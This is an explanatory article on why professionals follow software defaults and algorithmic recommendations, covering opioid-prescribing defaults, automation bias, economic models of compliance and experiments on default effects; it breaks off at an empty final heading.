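# Algorithmic recommendations as defaults in clinical and professional work

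## What counts as a default, and what following one can mean

A default is the option that is already filled in, or that takes effect if a person changes nothing. Software in hospitals, courts and offices is full of them. In early 2018, when a doctor in the emergency department of a trauma hospital in Memphis, Tennessee, opened a discharge prescription for oxycodone/acetaminophen, an opioid painkiller, the quantity was already set to 20 tablets. The prescription was for 20 unless the doctor typed another number. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital emptied the quantity box on 1 March 2018, so that every prescriber had to enter a figure, and the median prescription went from 20 tablets to 12.

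The default may not account for the whole drop, because this was a before-and-after comparison in a single hospital, at a time of growing national and state attention to opioid prescribing. Even a perfect comparison would not show why doctors had kept the 20. One may have thought it the right amount, another may have been in a hurry, and a third may have wrongly supposed that somebody in the pharmacy had worked the figure out, when the hospital had set it to speed up prescribing. The record looks the same in every case and shows only compliance, which means that the final decision matches the recommendation or default, whatever the reason. A decision that departs from the recommendation or default is an override.

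Professionals may comply because of the way the software presents an option or because they trust the tool's accuracy. How much each reason contributes depends first on exactly what is on the screen.

### Four arrangements

Writers on defaults use the word in different senses. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022), who advise policymakers, define the default as the option implemented for people who make no active selection. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, describe prescribing defaults as settings that pre-fill fields in a new order, which the prescriber can change freely. The policy default takes effect without anyone acting, whereas a doctor still has to sign a pre-filled prescription.

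The policy definition fits an order that takes effect unless someone cancels it, which is an opt-out design. Under an opt-in design, the action happens only if someone requests it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard illustration, organ donation. People tick a box to become donors on an opt-in form and to stay out on an opt-out form. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review by Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), includes a hospital intervention that stopped antibiotic orders automatically after 48 hours, so a decision was needed only to continue the course.

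A pre-filled value or text, such as the 20 tablets or a discharge summary drafted by software, has no effect until a professional signs it. The distinction between pre-filled content and opt-out orders is less clear in an order set, a prepared group of medical orders for one condition. Raban and colleagues describe a hospital that changed a platelet count in its post-transfusion order set from "optional" to "preselected". The doctor still signs the set, but one signature places every selected order, so the platelet count goes ahead unless she notices and removes it.

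Other software displays a recommendation and asks anyone who departs from it for a reason. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, describe an alert that appeared when physicians prescribed antibiotics. It summarised the guidelines and prompted physicians to write a justification into the health record, where colleagues could read it. The alert pre-filled nothing, but it made departing from the guidelines more work than following them.

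The most common kind of warning is an alert that changes nothing unless someone acts on it. A prediction model flags a patient as likely to develop sepsis, the doctor closes the window, and care goes on as before. According to Raban and colleagues, clinicians override between 46% and 100% of alerts, depending on the study. Many of these overrides are sensible, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, but the rate also depends on what happens when the clinician does nothing. Ignoring an alert counts as an override, while ignoring the box in Memphis counted as compliance. A doctor who clicks past everything will therefore seem to reject recommendations in a hospital that relies on alerts, but to follow them in one that pre-fills its orders.

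The usual alternative to a default is active choice, in which no option is pre-selected and the person must pick one to continue. The empty quantity box in Memphis is an example. Wang and Groene also apply the term to a prompt that required physicians to "accept" or "cancel" an order for a colonoscopy or mammogram. This prompt is less neutral than a blank box. Both answers take the same effort, one click, but the prompt includes a specific test for this patient, and a physician may well read it as advice.

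### Predictions and recommendations

Decision support is software that gives a professional a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a case. The default of 20 tablets does not qualify, because the number was the same for every patient, so clinicians had little reason to trust it as accurate for any one of them. When a hospital pre-fills the output of a prediction model, which is specific to the patient, it is harder to tell whether clinicians accept it because they trust it or because it is already filled in.

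A prediction estimates what will happen, while a recommendation names an action to take. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes work by the economist Alex Albright that arranges decisions along a spectrum: those made by people with no algorithmic information, by people who see predictions, by people who see both predictions and recommendations, and by rules that settle the outcome without people. A pre-filled recommendation belongs somewhere before the end of that spectrum, because a person still makes the decision, but only if they act.

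Kentucky's bail system gave judges a prediction and later added a recommendation. At first, judges saw a points-based assessment that rated a defendant's risk of misconduct before trial as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the legislature recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The prediction did not change. Such a recommendation depends on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and a professional can accept the prediction while rejecting that judgement. A doctor may agree that her patient has a 6% risk of a blood clot and still think the hospital wrong to recommend a scan for everyone above 5%.

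### What can lie behind compliance

A professional who follows a default may have made the same choice with nothing on the screen. A surgeon who always gives 20 tablets after a fracture repair matches a default of 20 by coincidence. Even after the Memphis box went blank, the upper quartile of prescriptions was still 20 tablets, so about a quarter or more were at least that large. Some of these may have reflected habits left over from the old setting. Lord and colleagues raise that possibility for the surgical residents, whose prescribing barely changed.

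Trust in accuracy means following a recommendation because the user believes the tool is likely to be right about the case. A radiologist who has seen the tool find tumours she missed may accept its mark on a scan she finds ambiguous.

The next three explanations come from research on defaults in general, and *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets them out together.

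Effort covers the clicks, time and thought needed to choose something other than the default. A resident at three in the morning keeps the default of 20 because choosing a better number would mean rereading the notes and thinking about how long the injury will hurt. Typing a new number takes a second, so nearly all the effort here is in deciding. Dinner and colleagues treat the physical effort of responding and the effort of working out what one wants as separate parts of the same explanation.

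Implied endorsement is the inference that whoever set the default thinks it is the right choice. For example, a doctor new to the hospital takes a default of 20 tablets to be what the pharmacy advises. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein use experiments on organ donation and retirement saving to argue that defaults work partly in this way, because the choice of default can reveal what policymakers think. Implied endorsement is easy to confuse with trust in accuracy, but it concerns the people who configured the screen, not how accurately the tool assesses the patient. It can still increase that trust, since a doctor who finds a model's recommendation already ticked may reasonably suppose that somebody at the hospital checked the model.

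Reference dependence means judging other options as gains or losses relative to the default, with losses weighing more. Unticking a pre-selected blood test feels like taking something away from the patient, though the same doctor might never have felt the test was missing if the box had started empty. Jachimowicz and colleagues call this channel "endowment", because people treat the pre-selected option as something they already have.

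Finally, following can protect the professional from blame. A doctor who orders the recommended scan can point to the protocol if things go badly, while one who cancels it and misses a clot has to defend her own decision. McKay reports Albright's similar reading of the Kentucky change, that once the legislature had recommended release without money bail, it could take some of the blame for a release that went wrong. A recommendation with some authority behind it can protect the professional even without a pre-filled box.

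A doctor can follow a default for several of these reasons at once. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) note in *The default pull* that the effects behind default choices all push in the same direction and are often impossible to tell apart from the choice alone, so separating them takes formal models and experiments designed for the purpose.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Anchoring is the pull of an initial number or piece of information on later judgements. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) explains that it works even when the starting point is arbitrary. In clinics, the anchor may be a triage label or another clinician's first impression. Unlike a default, an anchor need not be an option, and nothing takes effect if the person ignores it. A default effect can occur even when there is nothing to estimate, as with a yes-or-no question about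 organ donation.

A default that is a quantity can also act as an anchor. Dhingra and colleagues had 82 students divide ten points, worth real money, between themselves and an anonymous partner. The computer listed the possible splits in random order, and for some students the top one was already selected, as if by accident. When that option gave everything to the partner, an even split was among the most common choices. Students who chose it did not keep the default, but the default seems to have made them more generous. Across conditions, changing the default could shift average giving by 17% of the total.

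A doctor who would have prescribed 10 tablets might see a default of 20, think it excessive and settle on 15. The hospital's records would show an override, even though the default raised her prescription by half. When the default is a quantity, the share of people who keep it exactly can therefore understate its influence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) defines for clinical work. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

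A reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), shows how common commission errors can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, while seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

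The radiologists saw advice and gave ratings, so the effect of these suggestions did not depend on inaction. In Memphis there was a default but no automated judgement about the patient to over-rely on. Automation bias and default effects can therefore each occur without the other. They also differ in kind. Automation bias is a pattern that more than one of the reasons above can produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both overlooking signs of error, which reflects saved effort, and believing the system superior to one's own judgement, which reflects trust. Defaults can also contribute to automation bias. A systematic review cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that the presentation of advice and the effort of verifying it both mediate automation bias in clinical decision support, and pre-filling is one way of presenting advice.

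Putting people under time pressure doesn't separate the causes neatly either. If people over-relied on the tool mostly to save effort, we would expect them to rely on it more when hurried, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites experiments with conflicting results.

### Why the cause matters

Suppose a model recommends a scan for 100 patients and doctors order it for 90 of them. Then the hospital's mix of patients changes, and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. If doctors were ordering the scans because they trusted the model, orders should fall as they notice the useless scans, but if they were leaving a pre-ticked box alone, orders may not fall. Unticking the box takes the same effort as before and still feels like withholding something, and the hospital still appears to endorse the scan. A doctor who leaves the box ticked is also as protected from blame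 as before, unless the hospital withdraws its backing. Compliance depends directly on whether the scan is a good idea only when doctors trust the model or would have ordered the scan anyway from their own reading of the patient.

Trust tracks accuracy only when people find out about the errors. The mammogram readers came to trust the tool after ten correct suggestions, then followed many wrong ones. Better information about how often the tool is right is an obvious remedy for misplaced trust, but it will do little for a resident who keeps the default because she has no time to think about it.

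The remedy for a default effect also depends on its cause. Dinner and colleagues point out that if effort is responsible, making the alternative easier to choose should weaken the effect. In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck consider a planner who cannot tell whether people keep a default because it suits them or by mistake. They find that the best policy tends towards one of two opposite extremes, depending on the reason: setting defaults so that as few people as possible depart from them, or pushing everyone to choose actively. A hospital would therefore either pre-fill the quantity most of its doctors would pick or leave the box empty, and it cannot tell which is better from the number of doctors who kept the 20.

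## Models of why people keep a recommended option

A formal model can show what a doctor acting on each possible reason for keeping a recommended option would do, and where two reasons would lead her to different decisions. It cannot show why the Memphis doctors kept the 20 tablets. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) starts from the idea that a recommendation can affect a professional's decision by giving her information about the case and by making one kind of mistake worse for her than it would otherwise be.

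### Errors made against the recommendation

In one model, a professional chooses between a safe and a risky action without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. For example, a doctor must either test a patient for a blood clot (safe) or discharge him (risky). The loss is c_I for testing a healthy patient, c_II for discharging a patient with a clot, and zero for a correct decision.

If c_I is the loss from a needless test and c_II is the loss from a missed clot, a doctor who puts the probability of a clot at p faces an expected loss of p × c_II from discharging the patient and (1 − p) × c_I from testing. The two are equal when p is c_I/(c_I + c_II), so she should test patients above that threshold and discharge the rest. If a missed clot is four times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 20%.

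Now the software displays either "test" or "discharge". The doctor knows how it works and revises her probability accordingly. If the recommendation did nothing else, she would compare the revised probability with the same 20% threshold, and on average the recommendation could only improve her decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add two losses that count for the doctor but not for the hospital. She loses an extra Δ_II if she discharges a patient against a "test" recommendation and he turns out to have a clot, and an extra Δ_I if she tests a patient against a "discharge" recommendation and he turns out to be healthy. Both losses shift her threshold in favour of the recommended action. The last column below uses c_I = 1, c_II = 4, Δ_II = 5 and Δ_I = 1.

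| What the doctor sees | She discharges if the probability of a clot is at most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, or one that only informs her | c_I/(c_I+c_II) | 20% |
| "Test" | c_I/(c_I+c_II+Δ_II) | 10% |
| "Discharge" | (c_I+Δ_I)/(c_I+c_II+Δ_I) | 33% |

Suppose the software recommends "test" and the doctor, having taken that into account, puts the probability of a clot at 15%. Discharging the patient has an expected loss of 0.60 and testing him has an expected loss of 0.85, so she should discharge him. But she now assigns a loss of 9 instead of 4 to a missed clot, which raises the expected loss of discharging him to 1.35, so she orders a needless test.

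Another patient has a 25% probability of having the condition after a "discharge" recommendation. The expected loss is 0.75 from testing him and 1.00 from sending him home, so the doctor should test. But she counts a needless test as a loss of 2 instead of 1, which raises her expected loss from testing to 1.50, and she wrongly sends him home.

She has not overrated the software in either case. Both probabilities already include everything she can learn from the recommendation, so better information about the software's accuracy would not correct her.

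The larger the extra losses, the more often the doctor follows the recommendation, and at the extreme she overrides it only when she is certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this makes decisions worse from the hospital's point of view, because she acts less on what she alone knows about the patient. The harm tends to be greatest in hard cases, where she is likely to be wrong whatever she does and agreeing with the software becomes her main concern. In some settings she would do better with no recommendation.

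These results assume that the doctor and the hospital agree on how bad each kind of error is. If the doctor cares too little about missed clots, a reluctance to overrule a recommendation to test may improve her decisions.

One of two justifications McLaughlin and Spiess offer for the extra losses is blame, for instance in a malpractice claim. Needless tests seldom lead to lawsuits, so Δ_II is likely to be larger than Δ_I, and the distortion should mostly favour testing.

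The other justification is reference dependence. If the recommended action sets the reference point and losses count λ times as much as gains, the extra losses are (λ − 1) × c_I and (λ − 1) × c_II. A λ of 2.25 would give the Δ_II of 5 in the example. A doctor can therefore behave this way even if nobody will review her decision.

### A plain cost of changing

If there are no extra losses but changing the pre-filled choice takes effort, worth k in the same units, the doctor changes it only when the expected gain exceeds k. For the patient at 15%, the gain from switching to discharge is 0.85 − 0.60, or 0.25. If k is larger than that, she leaves "test" in place, as the doctor who fears blame does. The gain is also 0.25 for the patient at 25%, and she sends him home too.

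One observed choice therefore cannot distinguish the two causes, and many may not either. With an effort cost k, the threshold after "test" is (c_I − k)/(c_I+c_II), so k = 0.5 puts it at 10%, as does Δ_II = 5. A hospital could record thousands of decisions, and even know each doctor's probabilities, and still find the same threshold under either cause.

Fear of error and effort predict different choices in unusual cases. A doctor who is certain that a patient is healthy sees no risk of error in discharging him, so fear of error will not stop her from overriding a recommendation to test. If effort is the cause and k is above 1, she orders the test anyway, because the penalty for a needless test is only 1. McLaughlin and Spiess, who treat the flat penalty for overriding as an extension of their model, think it is less realistic for the settings they have in mind. It seems plausible for a tired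 resident whose software requires a written justification for every cancelled order.

If both error costs double, a k of 0.5 has less effect, and the threshold after "test" rises from 10% to 15%. Under loss aversion, the extra losses also double, so the threshold stays at 10%.

Goldin and Reck use a more general version of the effort model. In their version, people keep the default unless the best alternative beats it by more than an "as-if" cost, so called because people behave as if switching were costly, whether or not it is. This cost can reflect real effort, reference dependence, a habit of staying with the status quo, or a failure to notice that there was a choice.

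Present bias can also make a small effort weigh more in a decision. For the resident, the effort of changing an order comes now and the benefit comes later, so if she gives later benefits half weight, she acts as if the effort were twice as great as it is.

An estimate of k from people's choices therefore does not measure effort. Goldin and Reck cite two studies, both mainly about health insurance, that put the as-if cost of switching in the thousands of dollars. The estimates fell to hundreds of dollars once the researchers allowed for people who were not paying attention.

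When people are inattentive, a worse default also doesn't make them more likely to leave it. In the effort model it does, because they gain more by switching. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues tested this in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (2021), which studied low-income elderly people in Medicare's drug insurance programme in the United States. When a person's default plan changed from one year to the next, 96% accepted the new one. People whose randomly assigned plan suited them badly were hardly more likely to make an active choice than people whose plan suited them well, and the badly matched group then took much less medication.

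These consumers chose once a year, whereas a doctor sees the same screen many times a day and can draw on training. Still, if some doctors sign order sets without reading them, a harmful pre-selected order could remain selected about as often as a useful one.

Anchoring, which neither kind of switching cost describes, affects the choices of people who do change the default. Suppose a hospital lowers its default from 20 tablets to 12. Under the switching-cost model, fewer doctors should enter 10, because some who want 10 will settle for 12. Under the anchoring model, more should enter numbers near 12, including 10. Goldin and Reck report that data on retirement saving, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats fit the switching-cost model better.

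### Tests that separate the causes

A useful experiment changes a factor that affects one cause but not the others. Each column of the table shows how the tests should affect compliance if the cause named at the top is the only one operating.

| Test | Trust in accuracy | Effort | Implied endorsement | Extra loss for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make keeping and changing the option take the same clicks | No change | Falls | No change | No change |
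| Say that the pre-selection was arbitrary, but show the same prediction | No change | No change | Falls | Falls if the cause is blame; may persist if it is loss aversion |
| Make the tool less accurate and let users see its errors | Falls | Falls only where switching is now worth more than k | Falls if users conclude that nobody checked the tool | Falls only where the evidence now outweighs the extra loss |
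| Add a recommendation and leave the prediction as it was | No change | No change, unless the software also pre-fills it | Rises | Rises |

Real experiments don't separate the models as cleanly as the table does. Requiring the same number of clicks to keep or change a default doesn't reduce the effort of thinking about the choice. Telling doctors that a default is arbitrary works only if they believe it, and they may reasonably doubt that a hospital would pre-select treatments at random.

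Changing the accuracy of recommendations does the least to distinguish between the explanations, because compliance can drop whichever one is correct. This test is most informative when users see the errors and still comply as often as before, which rules out trust as the main reason.

The cleanest way to rule out trust as an explanation is to add a recommendation to an unchanged prediction, because users then learn nothing new about the case. Albright's bail study, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, takes a similar approach to isolate the effect of recommendations on judges. This design does not separate endorsement from blame, because a recommendation from an authority both endorses an option and affects blame for the decision.

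### When an endorsement is information

Reference dependence and fear of blame distort decisions in these models. Implied endorsement is harder to judge, because a default may contain information that a doctor would be wrong to ignore.

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a clot at 15%, then sees that a committee of specialists has pre-selected the test for patients like him. She believes such committees pre-select tests twice as often for groups where the patient turns out to have a clot as for groups where he does not. Her odds should therefore double from 15:85 to 30:85, or a probability of about 26%. This is above the 20% threshold for testing, so she is right to keep the test. She has followed the default because of what it implies about the patient's risk. If experimenters told her the pre-selection was arbitrary, her behaviour would change, but that change would not be evidence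 of bias.

How much weight people should give a default depends on what its designer knew and wanted. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, model this as communication between a person who sets the default and people who choose, each with some private evidence about which option is best. In the model, defaults are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer, and people with little information of their own rely on them most.

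In a laboratory test of the model, participants had to decide whether a set of nine cards held more red or more black ones. When their interests matched those of the person setting the default, 98% of defaults truthfully reflected the setter's evidence and participants accepted 90% of them. The figures were 75% and 74% when interests partly matched, and 56% and 58% when they conflicted.

Participants gave defaults less weight when they had good reason to. Those with very good evidence of their own almost always rejected a default that contradicted it. But when interests conflicted, participants with only moderately good evidence followed defaults somewhat too often and earned less as a result.

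In a hospital, this would mean that doctors rely more on a pharmacy committee's default than on a software vendor's, and more on either when the specialty is unfamiliar. But the screen seldom shows where a default came from. A doctor in Memphis who assumed that the pharmacy had chosen the default of 20 tablets would have been wrong, even though relying on it would have been sensible if the pharmacy had.

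A doctor can also count the same evidence twice. If a screen shows a 15% risk alongside a recommendation that the software derives from that number by a fixed rule, the recommendation adds no evidence about the patient. It only shows where the hospital has set its threshold. A doctor who raises her estimate because the score and the recommendation "agree" is making an error that economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this neglect, along with the overlap between what the person and the AI know, as central to the choice between assisting people and automating their decisions.

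The information a default conveys explains only part of why people keep it. *Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. The difference must come from something else, such as effort or reference dependence.

Saving effort can also be a sensible reason to keep a recommended option. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave people two tasks at once and found that a good default on one improved performance on the other because it freed their attention. A resident who accepts a well-chosen default quantity may be using the minute saved to care for a sicker patient.

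### Withholding the recommendation

If a recommendation distorts decisions, the designer can give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when doctors are too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to test, the software should generally recommend discharge in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend testing. In those cases, the best recommendation differs from the action the software would take if it decided alone.

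Their other remedy is for the software to make no recommendation when it is uncertain. They mention a sepsis model trained to return "I don't know". They argue that including such an answer alongside "test" and "discharge" gives the doctor more information, because it marks the patient as an intermediate case. They add that it leaves her with no recommendation to deviate from, so she can apply her own 20% threshold.

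The simplest example in their paper shows the size of both benefits. The doctor has one piece of evidence and the software another, each a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error count equally, a doctor working alone is wrong in 25% of cases. A two-way recommendation, based on whether the software's number is above or below 0.5, halves that to 12.5%, and a three-way recommendation, based on equal thirds of the range, reduces it to about 8.3%.

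Now suppose the doctor is so afraid of being wrong after overriding a "test" recommendation that she overrides it only when certain. She is then wrong in 18.75% of cases with the two-way recommendation and about 11.1% with the three-way one. Adding the neutral answer therefore reduces her error rate by 7.6 percentage points instead of 4.2.

Withholding loses more information when the doctor would otherwise see a full risk score. If the software hides every score between 10% and 33%, she can no longer tell a patient at 12% from one at 30%. This only harms the decisions of a doctor who feels no pull from recommendations. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding a narrow band of scores around 20% can still help a doctor who reads any score above that threshold as an instruction to test. Scores within the band differ little, so hiding them loses little information, while the extra loss she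 fears may apply in full as soon as the score crosses 20%.

The hospital would have to know roughly how strong that fear is before choosing the band. It would also have to make sure that doctors can't infer a patient's risk from a missing score. If the software withholds scores mostly for high-risk patients, doctors may start to treat a missing score as a recommendation to test.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a more tailored version. The software estimates how likely a particular person is to accept advice that contradicts her, then offers or withholds the advice based on that estimate.

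In the follow-up, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested withholding recommendations in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants could see which job each applicant wanted, but only the algorithm could see the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good hires, so participants needed help only with those for sales and communications.

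| Recommendations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The best guess, withheld in uncertain cases | 78.8% |
| A guess designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| The same targeted guess, withheld in uncertain cases | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations improved on the ordinary ones by 2.6 points. Aiming recommendations at the cases where people needed help produced a larger improvement. Combining the two brought no further gain, although a perfectly rational player would have done best with the combination. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when the rules are complicated. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong.

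The game's results support withholding uncertain recommendations, but they are weak evidence for the model behind that design. Players faced no audits or lawsuits, and the experiment did not vary the penalty for deviating, so the improvement may have come entirely from the extra information in a third answer. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen, who found that people rely more on advice when they receive it only some of the time. Where doctors already comply too readily, withholding uncertain recommendations could make them less willing to question the rest.

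## Experiments on what makes defaults work in general

Most experiments on defaults test ordinary people making choices for themselves about organ donation, savings or household purchases. They involve no algorithm, so they show what a default can do when people have no algorithm's accuracy to trust. A few also try to measure and compare the reasons defaults work.

Even a default that takes one click to change can have a large effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein in which people imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be organ donors there. When donating was the default, 82% chose it, compared with 42% when not donating was the default, a gap too large to be explained by the physical effort of answering.

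A third group answered a neutral question with no default, and 79% chose to donate. Nearly all of the gap between opt-in and opt-out therefore came from the opt-in form lowering the donation rate. A study that compared only those two forms would have missed this because it would have had no group without a default, which the empty box provided in Memphis.

### The light-bulb experiments

Dinner and colleagues asked online panel members to imagine that a contractor had just remodelled their home and fitted 18 new bulbs. Some were told the bulbs were incandescent, which cost $9 in total but waste electricity, and others that they were compact fluorescents, which cost $54 but use much less electricity. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs without charging for labour. In the first analysis, of 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20.2%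 when fluorescents were installed.

After choosing, participants rated how much they agreed with three possible reasons for their choice: that it was easier, that the contractor seemed to want it, and that they had thought about what most people would do. None of these ratings predicted who had kept the default.

Their thoughts about the bulbs did. Dinner and colleagues explain reference dependence through query theory, which holds that people decide by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as what is good about keeping an option and what is good about changing it. Answering the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the next. People therefore think of more reasons for the option they consider first, which tends to be the default. On this account, a doctor who finds a scan already ticked thinks first of what it might reveal. She then thinks of fewer objections, such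 as the radiation and the delay, than if the box had been empty.

To test the theory, the researchers had participants write down their thoughts before choosing and label each one as for or against one of the bulbs. Each list of thoughts has two scores, both between −1 and +1. The content score is the number of thoughts that favour the default, minus the number that favour the alternative, divided by the total. The order score is the median position of the thoughts that favour the alternative, minus the median position of those that favour the default, multiplied by two and divided by the total. Someone who lists three thoughts in favour of the default and then two against it has a content score of (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2, and an order score of 2 × (4.5 − 2)/5, or 1.

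People listed more thoughts in favour of whichever bulb was already installed, and they listed them earlier. Among the half whose thoughts favoured fluorescent bulbs more strongly, 6.2% chose incandescent ones, compared with 53.6% of the other half. Once the analysis controlled for the content of the lists, the default no longer had a significant effect on choice.

Query theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the default had changed people's minds in some other way and they then wrote down reasons for a choice they had already made.

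The second experiment, with 126 people in the analysis, measured effort by timing the decision. Participants chose first and listed their thoughts afterwards. The default effect was about as large as before (46.5% against 23.6%). Speed made no clear difference, with the faster half keeping the default 56.9% of the time and the slower half 62.3%. People who said they had picked the easier option were more likely to have kept the default, but this link disappeared once the analysis included their thoughts. Because the thoughts were listed after the choice, it is even more likely that some were justifications for it.

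In the third experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers controlled the order of participants' thoughts by telling them which bulb to make the case for first. When people started with the installed bulb, choices differed by 39 percentage points between the two default groups. When they started with the other bulb, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminated the default effect. But in both comparisons, the groups differed in both their instructions and their default. The 39-point difference therefore reflects the two influences acting in the same direction, and the 7-point difference reflects them acting in opposite directions. The experiment shows that making the case for the alternative first can offset a default, but it is weaker evidence that defaults normally work by changing the order of people's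 thoughts.

The scenario also favoured reference dependence. The bulbs were already in the ceiling, so they would feel more like a possession than a ticked box on an unsigned order would. Swapping them took almost no effort, and a contractor's choice of bulb is a weak recommendation. The purchase was hypothetical. The evidence against endorsement comes from asking people why they chose as they did, but people can take a default as a hint without realising it. Dinner and colleagues expect effort to matter more when a choice is difficult, and endorsement when it has social significance.

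### Defaults as advice

The main evidence for implied endorsement is still the set of experiments that McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein published in 2006. Participants playing the policymaker tended to set the default to the option they favoured, and participants told of a default tended to infer that the policymaker favoured it. But this finding doesn't show how much the inference affects what people choose.

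Defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever designed the choice, according to work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite. In Brown and Krishna's study of keyboards, computers and holiday packages, sceptical consumers were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Altmann and colleagues connect this to shoppers' suspicion of defaults set by profit-seeking firms.

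Effort and reference dependence do not easily explain such a reversal, since neither depends on who chose the default. If doctors react the same way, they could become less likely to prescribe an antibiotic because a software vendor had made it the default.

### Time and effort

Researchers have rarely varied how much effort it takes to opt out of a default, although governments have. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention that people in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. None of the experiments they reviewed included a comparable change.

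Several studies have instead varied the time or attention people had for a decision. White and colleagues gave people a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. Some had two seconds to decide, and others had longer or no limit. The table shows pooled estimates from their experiments, including pilots, which involved 2,359 people in all.

| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
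|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% |
| Longer or unlimited | 61% | 51% |

The default shifted donations by 45 points under time pressure and by 10 points without it. In the largest experiment, a preregistered study of 637 people from a representative US panel, the default made no significant difference when time was unlimited.

The two-second result may come from people who were recorded as choosing the default but had not answered, because the page moved on by itself when time ran out. In one experiment, people with the two-second limit took an average of two seconds, which suggests that many ran out of time. The default also had more influence on people who did not know about the limit (65 points) than on those who did (46 points). White and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the limit made a conscious effort to resist the default, but these people may also just have been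 ready to click in time.

A default can still take effect because someone fails to respond in time, as when a doctor signs a long order set before reaching every line. She then complies, but not because she trusts the recommendation or has judged it too much work to change.

Other tests have found no such effect. White and colleagues cite two. In one, people given a second mental task were no more likely to keep a default. In the other, advising people to take at least a minute to choose hotel amenities made no difference. White and colleagues argue that people in earlier studies took too long to decide for an effect to show. People in the hotel study took close to five minutes with or without the advice, and even the faster half in the light-bulb experiment averaged 23 seconds. If White and colleagues are right, lack of time matters for decisions made in a few seconds, and there is little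 evidence that it matters for those that take a minute or more.

### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from experiments that compared opt-in with opt-out. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

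The effects varied very widely around the average. Forty-six of the 58 results showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. About 98% of the variation between results came from differences between the studies rather than chance. That figure is high partly because a few studies were so large that even small differences between them counted as real. One German trial of green electricity tariffs supplied 41,952 of the participants, more than half the total. But the figure was still 93% when the researchers left out studies with more than 1,000 people. A hospital that sets a new default therefore can't assume that its effect will be close to the average.

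To find out why results differ, two trained coders judged how strongly each study's design was likely to involve each of the three causes, rating endorsement and effort from 0 to 2 and reference dependence as present or absent. Effects were 0.32 standard deviations larger for each extra point of endorsement and 0.31 larger when reference dependence was present. The effort rating was unrelated to effect size. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices.

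These comparisons can't prove what caused the differences, because nobody randomly assigned the possible causes across studies. For example, the studies with a strong implied endorsement might also have tended to ask about things people had never thought much about. People without firm preferences might follow any default, so an effect that came from the choice of question would look like an effect of endorsement. The analysis accounted for broad subject areas but not for how strongly people felt, which Jachimowicz and colleagues name as a likely influence.

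The ratings are also guesses by two readers about what went on in participants' minds. When the researchers reran the analysis with a method that accounts for several results coming from the same study, the link with reference dependence was no longer significant by the usual standard. They warn against reading much into the result for effort, because the experiments hardly varied how much effort it took to change the default.

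### The dispute over unpublished results

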